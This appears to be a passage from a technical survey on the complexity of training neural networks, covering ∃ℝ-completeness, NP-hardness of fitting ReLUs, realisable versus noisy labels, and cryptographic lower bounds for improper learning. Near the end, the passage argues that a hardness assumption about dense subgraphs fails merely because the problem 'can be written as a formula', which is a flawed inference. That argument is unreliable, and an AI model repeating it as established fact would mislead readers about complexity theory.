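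Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, proved that fitting a network can be as hard as any problem in ∃ℝ. Their network has one hidden layer and three outputs, and each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs. An input of 1 that passes through one hidden unit is multiplied by two weights, X and Y, so an example with label 1 can force X·Y = 1. Other examples force sums of weights to be 0. Constraints of the forms X·Y = 1 and X + Y = Z are enough to express every problem in ∃ℝ.

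This proof shares a weakness with Judd's, because it relies on choosing which connections the network has. The missing connections keep the products separate. Fitting a fully connected version of this linear network would be a standard regression problem with an explicit solution. Abrahamsen and colleagues only sketched how to extend the proof to ReLUs.

*Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) removes the need for a special architecture by proving that training is ∃ℝ-complete for fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs. The number of hidden units grows with the instance, the data use only 13 different labels, and the network must fit the data exactly.

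With two inputs, each ReLU folds the graph of the output along a straight line in the plane. A row of examples can fix the positions of several parallel folds and leave only the slope of one strip free. This slope represents a variable X. Where strips for different variables cross, their contributions add, so one example at the crossing can enforce X + Y = Z. Enforcing X·Y = 1 requires the second output. Both outputs use the same hidden units, so their folds lie on the same lines, which can force the slope in one output to be the reciprocal of the slope in the other.

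As a result, some training sets with whole-number coordinates can be fitted perfectly only with irrational weights. Bertschinger and colleagues show that any real algebraic number, such as √2, can be needed for such a fit. Every solvable instance in the reduction has a solution with a small bound on its slope, so the fitted functions need not be steep.

With a single output, the problem drops back into NP. The reason is the identity

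c·max(0, z) = ±max(0, |c|·z),

with which we can absorb the size of the output weight c into the hidden unit's own weights, so that only the sign of c remains. A short proof that a fit exists then lists these signs, together with the examples on which each hidden unit is active, meaning that its weighted sum is positive. Once these are known, the remaining conditions are linear in the weights, and linear programming can check them. With two outputs, a hidden unit has two outgoing weights c₁ and c₂, and we can absorb only one of them. Products of unknowns remain.

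Abrahamsen and colleagues suggest that ∃ℝ-completeness explains why people train networks with backpropagation rather than the solvers that work well on many NP-complete problems. This explanation is weak because backpropagation does not find exact irrational solutions either. Bertschinger and colleagues note that rounding the weights might bring approximate fitting into NP, though they know of no proof. They also see no direct consequence for learning. The ∃ℝ-completeness results therefore concern exact optimisation, and NP-hardness remains the more relevant obstacle for a method that tolerates small errors.

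### Two inputs and one output

As with threshold units, fitting remains hard for a fixed number of inputs if the number of hidden units may grow. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* proves that fitting data exactly with a ReLU network is NP-hard even with two inputs and one output.

Its reduction starts from a puzzle about logical formulas. Each clause lists three variables, and the question is whether some assignment makes exactly one variable in every clause true. The building block is a "levee", a straight ridge across the plane with a flat top of height 1. Four ReLUs produce a levee of direction s:

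max(0, t + 2) − max(0, t + 1) − max(0, t − 1) + max(0, t − 2), where t = x₂ − s·x₁.

At t = 0 this equals 2 − 1 = 1, and when |t| > 2 the terms cancel to 0.

To force a levee, the construction places examples along a short line with labels 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Any function that fits them must bend four times, which takes four ReLUs. Two more such rows nearby force the levee to be straight. The construction also places examples with label 0 where neighbouring permitted levees touch, so a levee at an intermediate angle would cover one of them and give it the wrong value. The levee therefore has only finitely many possible positions, even though the weights can vary continuously.

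Each variable gets a switch with two positions, true and false. Each clause gets a switch with three positions, one for each variable it could select to be true. An additional example with label 1 is placed wherever the levee for a clause's choice crosses the "false" levee of the corresponding variable. Heights add where levees cross, so exactly one of the two must be present to fit this label. If the clause selects the variable, the "false" levee must therefore be absent, which makes the variable true; otherwise, the "false" levee must be present. The network can therefore fit all examples with zero error if and only if the puzzle has a solution. For three clauses and five variables, the construction uses 32 ReLUs and 279 examples.

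The same paper treats the opposite case, with four ReLUs and a growing number of inputs. It reduces from the problem of finding two planes such that every segment from a point in one set, Q, to a point in another, P, crosses at least one of them. Points in Q get label 1 and points in P get label 0. Each segment also gets an example labelled 1 near its Q end and one labelled 0 near its P end. From Q to P along a segment, the output must bend downwards to leave the value 1 and then upwards to settle at 0. A ReLU can bend the output only upwards if its output weight is positive, and only downwards if the weight is negative. Among four ReLUs, one of the two signs occurs at most twice, so the planes of the units with that sign solve the original problem.

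This reduction shows that the problem is W[1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs d. In other words, running times such as 2ᵈ·n³ for n examples, where d does not affect the power of n, are impossible unless a widely believed conjecture fails. (The paper also derives sharper running-time bounds from a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis.)

### Exact training in polynomial time

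In 2018, Arora, Basu, Mianjy and Mukherjee published an exact algorithm for networks with one hidden layer and one output, for the case where the number of inputs d and the number of hidden units k are both constant. It tries every combination of output signs and every way k planes can divide the examples into active and inactive. For each combination, it finds the best weights by solving a convex optimisation problem, so it reaches the smallest possible error even when no perfect fit exists.

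The running time is about 2ᵏ·n^(dk), apart from factors polynomial in the length of the input. For n = 100 examples, d = 2 inputs and k = 3 hidden units, this is about 8 × 10¹² steps. With ten inputs instead of two, it is about 8 × 10⁶⁰.

*New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2023; full version 2026) points out a gap in the original argument. Arora and colleagues claimed that a plane can divide n points in d dimensions in at most 2·C(n, d) ways, where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d of the n points. For three points in three dimensions this gives 2, but there are four ways, since a plane can leave all three together or separate any one of them from the other two. Brand and colleagues prove a correct bound, of order n to a power proportional to d, and show how to list all the divisions.

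They also extend the algorithm to networks with several hidden layers and several outputs, provided that the network has constant size and each hidden unit has only one outgoing connection. Under this condition, the identity for absorbing output weights applies to every hidden unit. A unit in a deeper layer may not divide the original examples with a single plane. But examples that activate the same earlier units have all undergone the same linear transformation, so the unit still divides each such group with a plane. With w units in total, there are at most 2ʷ groups. The exponent of n in the running time is proportional to d·w·2ʷ, and this product is already 128 for two inputs and four units. The algorithm therefore runs in polynomial time in principle but is too slow to use in practice.

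Any ReLU network can meet the condition if we copy each hidden unit once for every outgoing connection. The larger network can compute everything the original can, and it can be trained in polynomial time if its size is constant. But it may fit data that the original cannot, so training it does not solve the original fitting problem. In the two-output networks of Bertschinger and colleagues, copying gives each output its own hidden units. Fitting then splits into two single-output problems, both in NP. The ∃ℝ-hardness of fitting the original networks therefore depends on the outputs sharing hidden units.

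### Finding the smallest network

Since copying makes a network larger, one might also ask for the smallest network that does a given job. Suppose we are given a ReLU network of any depth and an error tolerance, and want to approximate that network using two hidden layers with as few units as possible. Lee (October 2026) proved in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that finding this minimum number of units is NP-hard for every fixed number of inputs and outputs.

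The proof encodes a logical formula in the given network, which reads the binary digits of its first input as an assignment of true and false. The network's output rises to 1 where the digits satisfy the formula. If no assignment does, the output is so close to 0 everywhere that a network with no hidden units approximates it well enough. Otherwise, any adequate network with d inputs needs at least d + 2 hidden units. The hard part is finding out whether the given network's output is close to 0 everywhere. With 20 variables, a single satisfying assignment may produce only a plateau about 10⁻⁷ wide. Lee's theorem therefore concerns simplifying a network we already have, and it does not bound the difficulty of fitting a list of examples.

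### Exact fits and positive errors

Most of the hardness results above hold for realisable data. They extend to any fixed positive target error, because we can add contradictory examples that force the network to make exactly that error. They also rule out algorithms that guarantee an error within some factor of the optimum, because the optimal error on realisable data is zero, so these algorithms would have to achieve zero error too.

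A network can be easy to fit exactly even if it is hard to fit when some error is allowed. For example, a single ReLU is easy to fit exactly but hard to fit with the smallest possible error when no exact fit exists. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* gives another example, in which all output weights are positive. An exact-fit algorithm assigns the examples one by one to the linear pieces of the function, and each choice that is not forced by earlier ones removes at least one degree of freedom from the weights. After at most k(d + 1) + 1 such choices, it has either placed all examples or reached a contradiction, so the number of examples does not appear in the exponent of the running time. For a positive error, such a running time is unlikely even with one ReLU.

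In the table, d is the number of inputs and k the number of hidden units.

| Result | Architecture | Held fixed | Complexity | Exact fit or positive error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DasGupta and colleagues | Two clipped linear units, threshold output | k = 2 | NP-complete | Hard for an exact fit |
| Hammer | Two sigmoids, thresholded output | k = 2, weight bound, margin | NP-hard | Hard for error-free classification |
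| Abrahamsen and colleagues | One hidden layer of linear units, chosen connections | Three outputs | ∃ℝ-complete | Hard for an exact fit |
| Bertschinger and colleagues | One hidden layer of ReLUs, fully connected | d = 2, two outputs | ∃ℝ-complete | Hard for an exact fit |
| *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* | One hidden layer of ReLUs, one output | d = 2 | NP-hard | Hard for an exact fit |
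| Same paper | Four ReLUs, one output | k = 4 | W[1]-hard in d | Hard for an exact fit |
| Same paper | ReLUs with positive output weights | d and k | Polynomial, exponent independent of d and k | Easy for an exact fit only |
| Arora and colleagues | One hidden layer of ReLUs, one output | d and k | Polynomial | Easy for both |
| Brand and colleagues | ReLUs with one outgoing connection each, any depth | Whole network | Polynomial | Easy for both |
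| Lee | Two hidden layers of ReLUs, size to be minimised | d and number of outputs | NP-hard | Hard for a positive tolerance; no training set |

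## What assuming realisable data separates, and what it makes easier

Most of the hardness results so far hold even when a perfect fit exists, so assuming one does not make training easy. Theorists often assume one anyway because it helps them find out why training failed. A trained network can have a high error because no network of its kind fits the data well, because the training set was too small, or because the algorithm did not find the best weights. Assuming a perfect fit rules out the first cause.

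### Three sources of error

Let L(h) be the loss of a predictor h on new examples, here the average squared difference between its output and the label, and let L̂(h) be its loss on the training set. Within the class of networks, h* has the lowest L and ĥ has the lowest L̂. The algorithm returns some network h, whose loss we can write as

L(h) = L(h*) + [L̂(h) − L̂(ĥ)] + [L(h) − L̂(h) + L̂(ĥ) − L(h*)].

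The approximation error L(h*) would remain even with unlimited data and computing time. The first bracket is the optimisation error, the extra training loss due to the algorithm not finding the best weights. The last bracket is the estimation error, which arises because the training set is only a sample. If every network's training loss is within τ of its true loss, the estimation error lies between −2τ and 2τ.

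More examples reduce τ. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, consider sums of k ReLUs with input and weight vectors of length at most 1. About k⁴/ε² examples are enough to bring the training loss within ε of the true loss, or about k²/ε if the data is realisable, apart from logarithmic factors. Neither number depends on the input dimension.

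Now suppose training stops at a loss of 0.2. If the labels are 0 or 1 and a random fifth of them have been flipped, even the best predictor has an expected squared loss of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the network also cannot express the underlying pattern exactly, the lowest attainable loss might be 0.19, and the algorithm has done nearly as well as it could. But on other data the lowest attainable loss might be 0.01, in which case the algorithm has failed badly. We can't tell these cases apart from the loss of 0.2 alone, and finding the lowest attainable loss means solving the training problem.

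For realisable data, L(h*) and L̂(ĥ) are both 0, so the whole training loss of 0.2 is optimisation error, whatever the sample size. We need a large sample only to conclude that the loss on new examples is also close to 0.2.

### One ReLU

A single ReLU shows most clearly what the assumption makes easier. Manurangsi and Reichman (2018), in *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)*, point out that fitting it to realisable data is a linear program. The condition max(0, w·x) = y means

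w·x = y if y is positive, and w·x ≤ 0 if y is 0.

For example, suppose the input (1,0) has label 2, (1,1) has label 1, (2,1) has label 3 and (0,1) has label 0. The conditions are then w₁ = 2, w₁ + w₂ = 1, 2w₁ + w₂ = 3 and w₂ ≤ 0, which give w = (2, −1). A threshold term adds only one more unknown.

With arbitrary labels, the conditions may contradict each other, and the goal becomes to minimise the total squared error. Examples with label 0 are still easy to handle, because their loss max(0, w·x)² is a convex function of the weights. For a positive label y, however, the loss is y² whenever w·x ≤ 0. The best ReLU may therefore output 0 on some positive examples and incur a loss of y² on each. Once we know which examples these are, finding the weights is a convex problem, but p positive examples have 2ᵖ possible subsets.

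Manurangsi and Reichman turn this choice into Set Cover, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether t subsets from a given list can together contain every element of a set. Take the elements 1, 2 and 3 and the subsets A = {1,2}, B = {2,3} and C = {1,3}. The ReLU has a weight for each subset and two auxiliary weights, a and e. For a small number γ, the examples express the conditions

max(0, a) = 1, and max(0, e) = γ, repeated t + 1 times
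max(0, a + w_A + w_C) = 0 for element 1, which lies in A and C, and similarly for elements 2 and 3
max(0, e + w_A) = γ for subset A, and similarly for B and C.

To choose A and B, we set w_A = w_B = −1, w_C = 0, a = 1 and e = γ. All element conditions then hold, but the conditions for A and B fail by γ each, so the total squared error is 2γ². Setting all three subset weights to −½ would also satisfy the element conditions, but then the conditions for all three subsets fail and the error is 3γ². The half-weights would have a lower error under a linear penalty, but the ReLU's loss is the same at −½ as at −1.

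In general, if γ is small enough, violating an element condition adds far more squared error than violating the conditions for several subsets. A total squared error of at most tγ² is therefore possible if and only if some t subsets cover all the elements, so finding the best weights for a single ReLU is NP-hard.

Both papers use a more elaborate reduction to show that even approximating the lowest squared error for n inputs and m examples is NP-hard. The approximation factor they rule out grows faster than any power of log(nm), but more slowly than any fixed power of nm. So with arbitrary labels, we cannot in general even estimate how much of a ReLU's loss is due to the algorithm.

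The errors in these constructions are tiny, but Manurangsi and Reichman note that scaling up the inputs makes the errors as large as we like. When inputs and weights have length at most 1, however, an algorithm by Goel and colleagues comes within ε of the lowest loss in time 2^O(1/ε²) times a polynomial in n and m, so the running time is polynomial for fixed ε.

A single threshold unit is also easy to fit to realisable data and hard to fit to arbitrary labels. The reason is similar, since a misclassified example adds the same amount to the loss however far it lies on the wrong side of the boundary.

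### Two ReLUs

With a second ReLU, the problem becomes hard again even if a perfect fit exists. A positive label determines only the sum of the two units' outputs, not how much each should contribute.

Manurangsi and Reichman prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a sum of two ReLUs can fit a training set with zero error. Their reduction starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃". The two units have weights wᵢ and wᵢ′ for each variable Xᵢ, and one further weight each, v and v′. For every variable, two examples require

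max(0, wᵢ) + max(0, wᵢ′) = 1 and max(0, −wᵢ) + max(0, −wᵢ′) = 1.

The positive parts of the two weights must add up to 1, and so must the negative parts. One of the weights is therefore 1 and the other is −1. We read wᵢ = 1 as "Xᵢ is true", and the second unit then holds the opposite assignment. Another example requires max(0, v) + max(0, v′) = 4, so v and v′ cannot both exceed 2. We can call the units by such names that v ≤ 2. For the clause above, the last example requires

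max(0, −v − w₁ − w₂ + w₃) + max(0, −v′ − w₁′ − w₂′ + w₃′) = 0.

If the assignment violated the clause, w₁ and w₂ would be −1 and w₃ would be 1. The first term would be 3 − v, which is at least 1, so the network would miss the label. Conversely, given an assignment that satisfies every clause, we set v = 1 and v′ = 3. At least one part of the clause is true, so the first weighted sum is at most −1 + 1 = 0. The second is at most −3 + 3 = 0 for any assignment, so the network fits all the examples.

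An algorithm that quickly fits two ReLUs to all realisable data would therefore solve 3SAT, by the same time-limit argument as for three threshold units.

Goel and colleagues extend the result to every constant number k ≥ 2 of ReLUs. They start from the version of Set-Splitting with k parts. Each unit stands for one part, and a positive weight for an element puts the element in that part. For each element, an example with label 1 ensures that at least one of its k weights is positive. For each subset, an example with label 0 requires the weights of the subset's elements to sum to at most 0 in every unit. The elements therefore cannot all be in the same part, because their weights in that unit would all be positive and so would their sum.

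This last condition relies on the network adding the units' outputs, since a unit with a negative output weight could cancel another. Goel and colleagues therefore add examples that only a network with positive output weights can fit. Finding a fit is then hard even if the labels come from a network with only positive output weights and the learner may use negative ones.

Some papers credit Blum and Rivest with proving that training ReLU networks is NP-hard, but Manurangsi and Reichman, as well as Goel and colleagues, write that they do not see how to derive this from Blum and Rivest's result for threshold networks. A ReLU network can replace a threshold network, but it can also compute other functions. A training set that encodes an unsolvable problem, and so cannot be fitted perfectly by a threshold network, might therefore be fitted perfectly by a ReLU network.

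Realisability does help a learner that tolerates a small error. For inputs and weights of length at most 1, Goel and colleagues draw a sample and run a version of Arora and colleagues' exhaustive search on it. With m examples, this version tries about 2^(km) combinations of active and inactive units. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the sample sizes given earlier are 1,600 examples for arbitrary labels and 40 for realisable data when k = 2 and ε = 0.1. Realisability therefore reduces the number of combinations from 2³²⁰⁰ to 2⁸⁰, which is still too many to try.

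Goel and colleagues also argued that the exponents in these running times, of order 1/ε² and 1/ε, are the best possible. For realisable data, they assumed a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that 3SAT with n variables takes time exponential in n. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports, so the stronger form fails too. For arbitrary labels, they assumed that approximating the densest group of a given size takes exponential time in a graph whose nodes have few neighbours. This assumption also fails, because the problem can be written as a formula with a number of variables proportional to the number of nodes. The lower bounds on the exponents might still be true, but they now lack a proof. The NP-hardness results are unaffected because they need only P ≠ NP.

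### Arbitrary labels on Gaussian inputs

The training sets in these reductions are artificial. For a single ReLU, arbitrary labels are less harmful on well-behaved inputs, but they still make some guarantees hard to reach. Let OPT be the lowest loss of any ReLU. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2026) states that, without assumptions about the inputs, it is intractable to reach a loss of C·OPT for any constant C. On Gaussian inputs, efficient algorithms reach C·OPT + ε for some constant C. Reaching OPT + ε remains hard even on Gaussian inputs.

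The evidence for this last statement concerns statistical query algorithms, which receive approximate averages over the data rather than individual examples. *The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals* (2021) shows that for n inputs, any such algorithm needs resources of at least n to a power proportional to 1/ε. The halfspace learners described earlier, which reach OPT + ε on Gaussian inputs, also slow down quickly as ε shrinks. However, *Near-Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLUs* (2020) cites polynomial-time algorithms for halfspaces that reach a constant multiple of OPT, plus ε.

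If the labels have no noise, plain gradient descent learns a single ReLU on Gaussian inputs in polynomial time, as *Time/Accuracy Tradeoffs for Learning a ReLU with respect to Gaussian Marginals* (2019) recounts. With arbitrary labels, gradient descent can fail to get within a constant factor of OPT, the lowest error any ReLU achieves. Guo and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals*, trace this failure to ReLUs with a high threshold, which output 0 on almost all inputs.

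Suppose a single input x is Gaussian, the target is max(0, x − 4), and the labels equal the target except that they are 0.0003 instead of 0 for x < 0. The average square of this noise is only about a seventieth of the target's, so the target fits the labels very well. But the noise affects half of all inputs, while the target is positive on about 3 in 100,000. The noise therefore contributes almost four times as much as the target to the average of x times the label, with the opposite sign, so a method that follows this average moves in the wrong direction.

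Many versions of gradient descent on the squared loss use only averages of the label multiplied by some function of the input. Guo and Vijayaraghavan prove that no efficient method of this kind reaches a constant multiple of OPT for every threshold. Their algorithm reaches this guarantee by selecting the examples with large labels, finding the direction in which those inputs vary most, and then improving this direction with reweighted gradient steps. For thresholds of moderate size, earlier work showed that gradient descent is enough.

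### Teacher and student networks

To obtain realisable data for an experiment, researchers usually use the outputs of one network, the teacher, as labels and train another network, the student, to reproduce them. The inputs can be random numbers or real images. If the student has at least as many units in each layer as the teacher, it can fit the data perfectly by copying the teacher's weights and setting any surplus weights to 0. Many other choices of weights also fit perfectly, because reordering the units within a hidden layer does not change the function.

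Sagun, Güney and colleagues (2014), in *Explorations on High Dimensional Landscapes*, tried this with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained a teacher with hidden layers of 500 and 300 ReLUs on half of the training images. For each image in the other half, they replaced the correct digit with the teacher's probabilities for the ten digits. They then trained students on these labels with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using a few examples at a time. No student reached zero training loss. A student of the same size as the teacher stopped at 0.0170, and one with two hidden layers of 1,200 units stopped at 0.0168. Sagun and colleagues concluded that the algorithm had either got stuck or slowed down almost completely in a flat region, although zero-loss solutions were known to exist.

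How convincing this is depends on the cost function. The teacher was trained with cross-entropy, which penalises a network for assigning low probability to the correct label. If the labels are themselves probabilities, even a perfect copy of the teacher has a positive cross-entropy, equal to the entropy of the labels. A teacher that gives one digit a probability of 99.8% and another 0.2% produces labels with an entropy of about 0.014. So if the students were also trained with cross-entropy, 0.017 could be close to the minimum, and it would be unsurprising that students of very different sizes reached almost the same cost. Subtracting the entropy of the labels fixes this, as does using the squared loss, whose minimum is 0. Even with the squared loss, students learning from small ReLU teachers can get stuck in spurious local minima, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss although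 a better setting exists.

### Lower bounds and guarantees

A lower bound is stronger if it holds for realisable data. For example, *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) proves hardness for labels that are exactly the output of some network, so the hardness cannot come from label noise.

An algorithm's guarantee, on the other hand, is weaker if it needs realisable data. In the example with four inputs, suppose someone records the label 3 as 3.01. The three equations then contradict each other, so the linear program has no solution, even though w = (2, −1) still fits almost perfectly. A guarantee for realisable data does not cover this case. A programmer could allow small deviations, but the guarantee would then need a new proof and some assumption about the deviations.

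This matters because real labels are rarely exact, and nobody has reason to think that a small network produced them. These are two different problems, and the noise is much the easier of them. Let g(x) be the average label for input x, and let V be the average variance of the labels around g. Zheng (2026), in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, uses the identity

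L(h) = V + E[(g(x) − h(x))²],

where E is the average over the inputs. The noise adds the same amount V to the loss of every predictor. If g itself belongs to the class, the lowest attainable loss is V, and in an experiment we can choose V ourselves. With V = 0.16, a loss of 0.2 on a large sample means that the algorithm missed the optimum by 0.04. The diagnosis works as it does for realisable data.

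Algorithms can often handle such noise too. In *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time*, Goel and Klivans (2017) adopt this noise model because the agnostic one seems intractable even for a single ReLU. Zheng gives an algorithm for learning sums of k ReLUs with positive output weights that add up to at most 1. If the inputs are Gaussian and the average label for each input is given by such a sum, the algorithm learns it in time polynomial in the input dimension, k and 1/ε, and the time grows only linearly with the noise variance.

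It is more serious if g lies outside the class. Let A be the smallest average squared distance between g and any network in the class. Zheng's guarantee for arbitrary labels is a loss of at most

V + C·k³·log^(9/2)(2k/ε)·A + ε, where C is a constant.

The noise appears only once, but the misfit is multiplied by a factor that grows with the size of the network. For k = 10 and A = 0.001, k³A = 1, so the middle term reaches 1 even before we include C and the logarithm. Since no function in the class has an average square above ½, the guarantee is then no better than one for always answering 0. A small departure from realisability can make a guarantee useless, even if the algorithm still works well in practice.

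### Why an exact fit does not imply a small teacher

One reply is that large networks routinely fit their training sets exactly, so real data are realisable after all. This is true of the training set, but it would be true of almost any training set. Suppose we have m different inputs with any labels y₁, …, yₘ. We choose a direction a for which the numbers t = a·x all differ, and sort the examples so that t₁ < … < tₘ. The network

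f(x) = y₁ + c₁·max(0, t − t₁) + … + cₘ₋₁·max(0, t − tₘ₋₁)

can then pass through every label. The coefficient c₁ is the slope from the first label to the second, and each later coefficient is the change in slope at the next example. A computer finds them almost instantly. The construction contradicts none of the NP-hardness results, because, as Goel and colleagues stress, these concern networks with far fewer units than examples.

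It works equally well if the labels are random, so the existence of a fit reveals nothing about the labels of new inputs. In terms of the decomposition, the optimisation error is 0 and the estimation error can be as large as we like. For a perfect fit to be informative, the network has to be small compared with the sample. By the bound of about k²/ε examples, again without constants and logarithms, a class with 10 hidden units and ε = 0.01 needs about 10,000 examples. For a class with 10,000 units the same bound gives 10¹⁰, so it promises nothing about a network that has as many units as there are examples. (Large networks often predict well all the same, but the reason cannot be merely that they fit the data.)

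Assuming a small teacher therefore means assuming that a simple rule produces all the labels, including those outside the training set. The student can be larger. Goel and colleagues suggest that training networks with many more units than necessary may get around their hardness results. Such a student is an improper learner for the teacher's class, so the NP-hardness of finding a small network that fits the data does not apply to it.

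## Realisable data remain hard when any predictor may be returned

The NP-hardness theorems do not apply to a student larger than its teacher, so extra units might make training easier, and there is some evidence that they do. Livni and colleagues passed random 150-dimensional inputs through a random teacher with 60 hidden ReLUs, then trained students with one, two, four and eight times as many hidden units on the teacher's outputs. Stochastic gradient descent converged much faster for the larger students.

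Under assumptions from cryptography and average-case complexity, no improper learner is fast for every input distribution, even if a small two-layer network produces every label exactly.

### Why the NP-hardness argument fails

The earlier reductions fail for improper learners because such a learner can also fit the data from an unsolvable puzzle, as the rule with product inputs did for Set-Splitting. A cleverer reduction from an NP-hard problem probably would not help. *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* cites a proof by Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao that many standard ways of constructing such a reduction fail unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. (This hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes above NP, and most researchers believe its levels are all different.) Lower bounds for improper learning therefore start from problems that seem hard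 on random instances, not only in the worst case.

### Learning to decrypt

Michael Kearns and Valiant introduced the first general method in 1989, with a journal version in 1994. It uses public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can encrypt messages of her choice to produce as many pairs of ciphertext and message as she likes. These pairs are training data for the decryption function, with the ciphertext as the input and the message as the label. If some network in a class can compute decryption, an efficient learner for that class would give the eavesdropper a fast predictor that also decrypts other people's messages. This would break the code whether the predictor was a small network, a large network or something else.

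Servedio explains the method with a version of the RSA cryptosystem. The public key is a number N = pq, where p and q are large secret primes that both leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. To encrypt a message x, we compute

y = x³ mod N,

the remainder of x³ after division by N. Someone who knows p and q can compute d = (2(p − 1)(q − 1) + 1)/3 and decrypt with x = yᵈ mod N. For p = 5 and q = 11, N is 55 and d is 27. The message 7 becomes 343 mod 55 = 13, and 13²⁷ mod 55 gives back 7. In practice N has hundreds of digits. The assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can find such cube roots without knowing p and q, even for a small but non-negligible fraction of ciphertexts.

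Since a label is a single bit, each bit of the message gives a separate learning problem. If N has 2,000 bits and a learner could predict each bit of the message with an error of at most 1/8,000, the 2,000 predictions together would recover the whole message with probability at least ¾. The assumption rules this out, so the class of all these bit functions has no efficient learner. The data are realisable because, for a fixed N and d, every label is the corresponding bit of yᵈ mod N.

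A network that computes yᵈ from y in the usual way needs many layers, because it has to square numbers repeatedly. Kearns and Valiant avoided this by including the squares in the input, so the network receives the list y, y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on, all modulo N. The longer input cannot make learning easier, since a learner that receives only y can quickly compute the rest of the list. But it makes the function simpler, because the network only has to multiply the numbers selected by the secret key and take the remainder modulo N. In the example, the list for y = 13 is 13, 4, 16, 36, 31. Because 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, the network multiplies 13, 4, 36 and 31 and takes the remainder modulo 55, which is again 7.

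Kearns and Valiant used similar ideas to prove that threshold networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many units are hard to learn. Their proof depends on being able to choose the input distribution. In the RSA example, each number in the list is the square of the one before it, modulo N, so the inputs are far from independent.

### Lattice-based encryption and two-layer networks

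Extending the argument to networks with only two layers requires a cryptosystem that is even simpler to decrypt. *Cryptographic Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Klivans and Sherstov, 2006) uses two cryptosystems by Oded Regev that are based on lattices. A lattice consists of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors. The paper assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the shortest non-zero vector in an n-dimensional lattice, even if that vector is shorter by a factor of about n^1.5 than every lattice vector that is not a multiple of it.

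A simplified version of the decryption step shows how halfspaces come in. Suppose that a ciphertext is a list of whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ from 0 to 19, and that the secret key is another such list s₁, …, sₙ. The receiver computes

z = s₁a₁ + … + sₙaₙ.

If the message is 0, z lies close to a multiple of 20. If the message is 1, z lies close to 10, 30, 50 or another number halfway between two multiples. The message is therefore 1 exactly when z avoids the bands around 0, 20, 40 and so on, which means that all of these inequalities hold:

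(z + 5)(z − 5) > 0, (z − 15)(z − 25) > 0, (z − 35)(z − 45) > 0, …

Since z is at most 361n, about 18n inequalities are enough. Each is quadratic in the inputs. If we supply all products of pairs of inputs as additional inputs, as in the earlier XOR example, each inequality describes a halfspace. Decryption is then an intersection of polynomially many halfspaces, which a threshold network with one hidden layer can compute. (Decryption in Regev's systems occasionally fails, but so rarely that a sample of polynomial size almost certainly contains no wrong label.)

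Klivans and Sherstov concluded that for any constant ε > 0, a polynomial-time learner for intersections of n^ε halfspaces would solve the lattice problem in polynomial time. The exponent can be as small as we like because we can add inputs that are always zero. Suppose intersections of n² halfspaces are hard to learn with n inputs. If we append zeros until there are n²⁰ inputs, the number of halfspaces is the tenth root of the number of inputs. A running time polynomial in n²⁰ is still polynomial in n, so the padded problem is as hard as the original. *Improved Hardness of Intersections of Halfspaces* (2024) mentions a later result that reduces the number of halfspaces to a fixed power of log n.

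### Telling realisable data from random labels

Amit Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz developed a second method in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*. It uses the fact that a fast learner cannot do well on a large sample with random labels, whatever kind of predictor it returns.

Suppose a learner reads 1,000 examples, each with 100 input bits and a one-bit label, and also uses 9,000 random bits. Its output depends only on these 110,000 bits, so it can return at most 2¹¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different predictors. Now suppose a million examples are each labelled by a fair coin flip. A standard bound on coin flips shows that a fixed predictor gets at most a quarter of m such labels wrong with probability at most 2^(−m/8), which is 2⁻¹²⁵⁰⁰⁰ here. The probability that any of the learner's possible predictors does so well is therefore at most 2⁻¹⁵⁰⁰⁰.

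This gives a test for whether a large sample is realisable. We run the learner on examples drawn from the sample, with a target error of ¼, and then check the returned predictor on the whole sample. The predictor will probably get at most a quarter of the labels wrong if the data are realisable, and will almost certainly get more wrong if the labels are random. So if no fast algorithm can tell realisable samples from randomly labelled ones, no fast learner exists, whether proper or improper.

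The sample has to be larger than the number of bits the learner uses. A polynomial-time learner could use n² bits or n¹⁰⁰ bits, so a proof must show that the two kinds of sample are hard to tell apart at size nᵈ for every constant d.

### Turning a logical formula into training data

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's*, applied this method to random K-SAT formulas. Such a formula is a list of clauses, each an OR of K randomly chosen variables or negated variables. If the list is long enough, almost certainly no assignment satisfies every clause. For K = 3, a given assignment satisfies each random clause with probability 7/8. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, so the expected number that satisfy all m clauses is 2ⁿ·(7/8)ᵐ, which tends to 0 as n grows if m is greater than about 5.2n.

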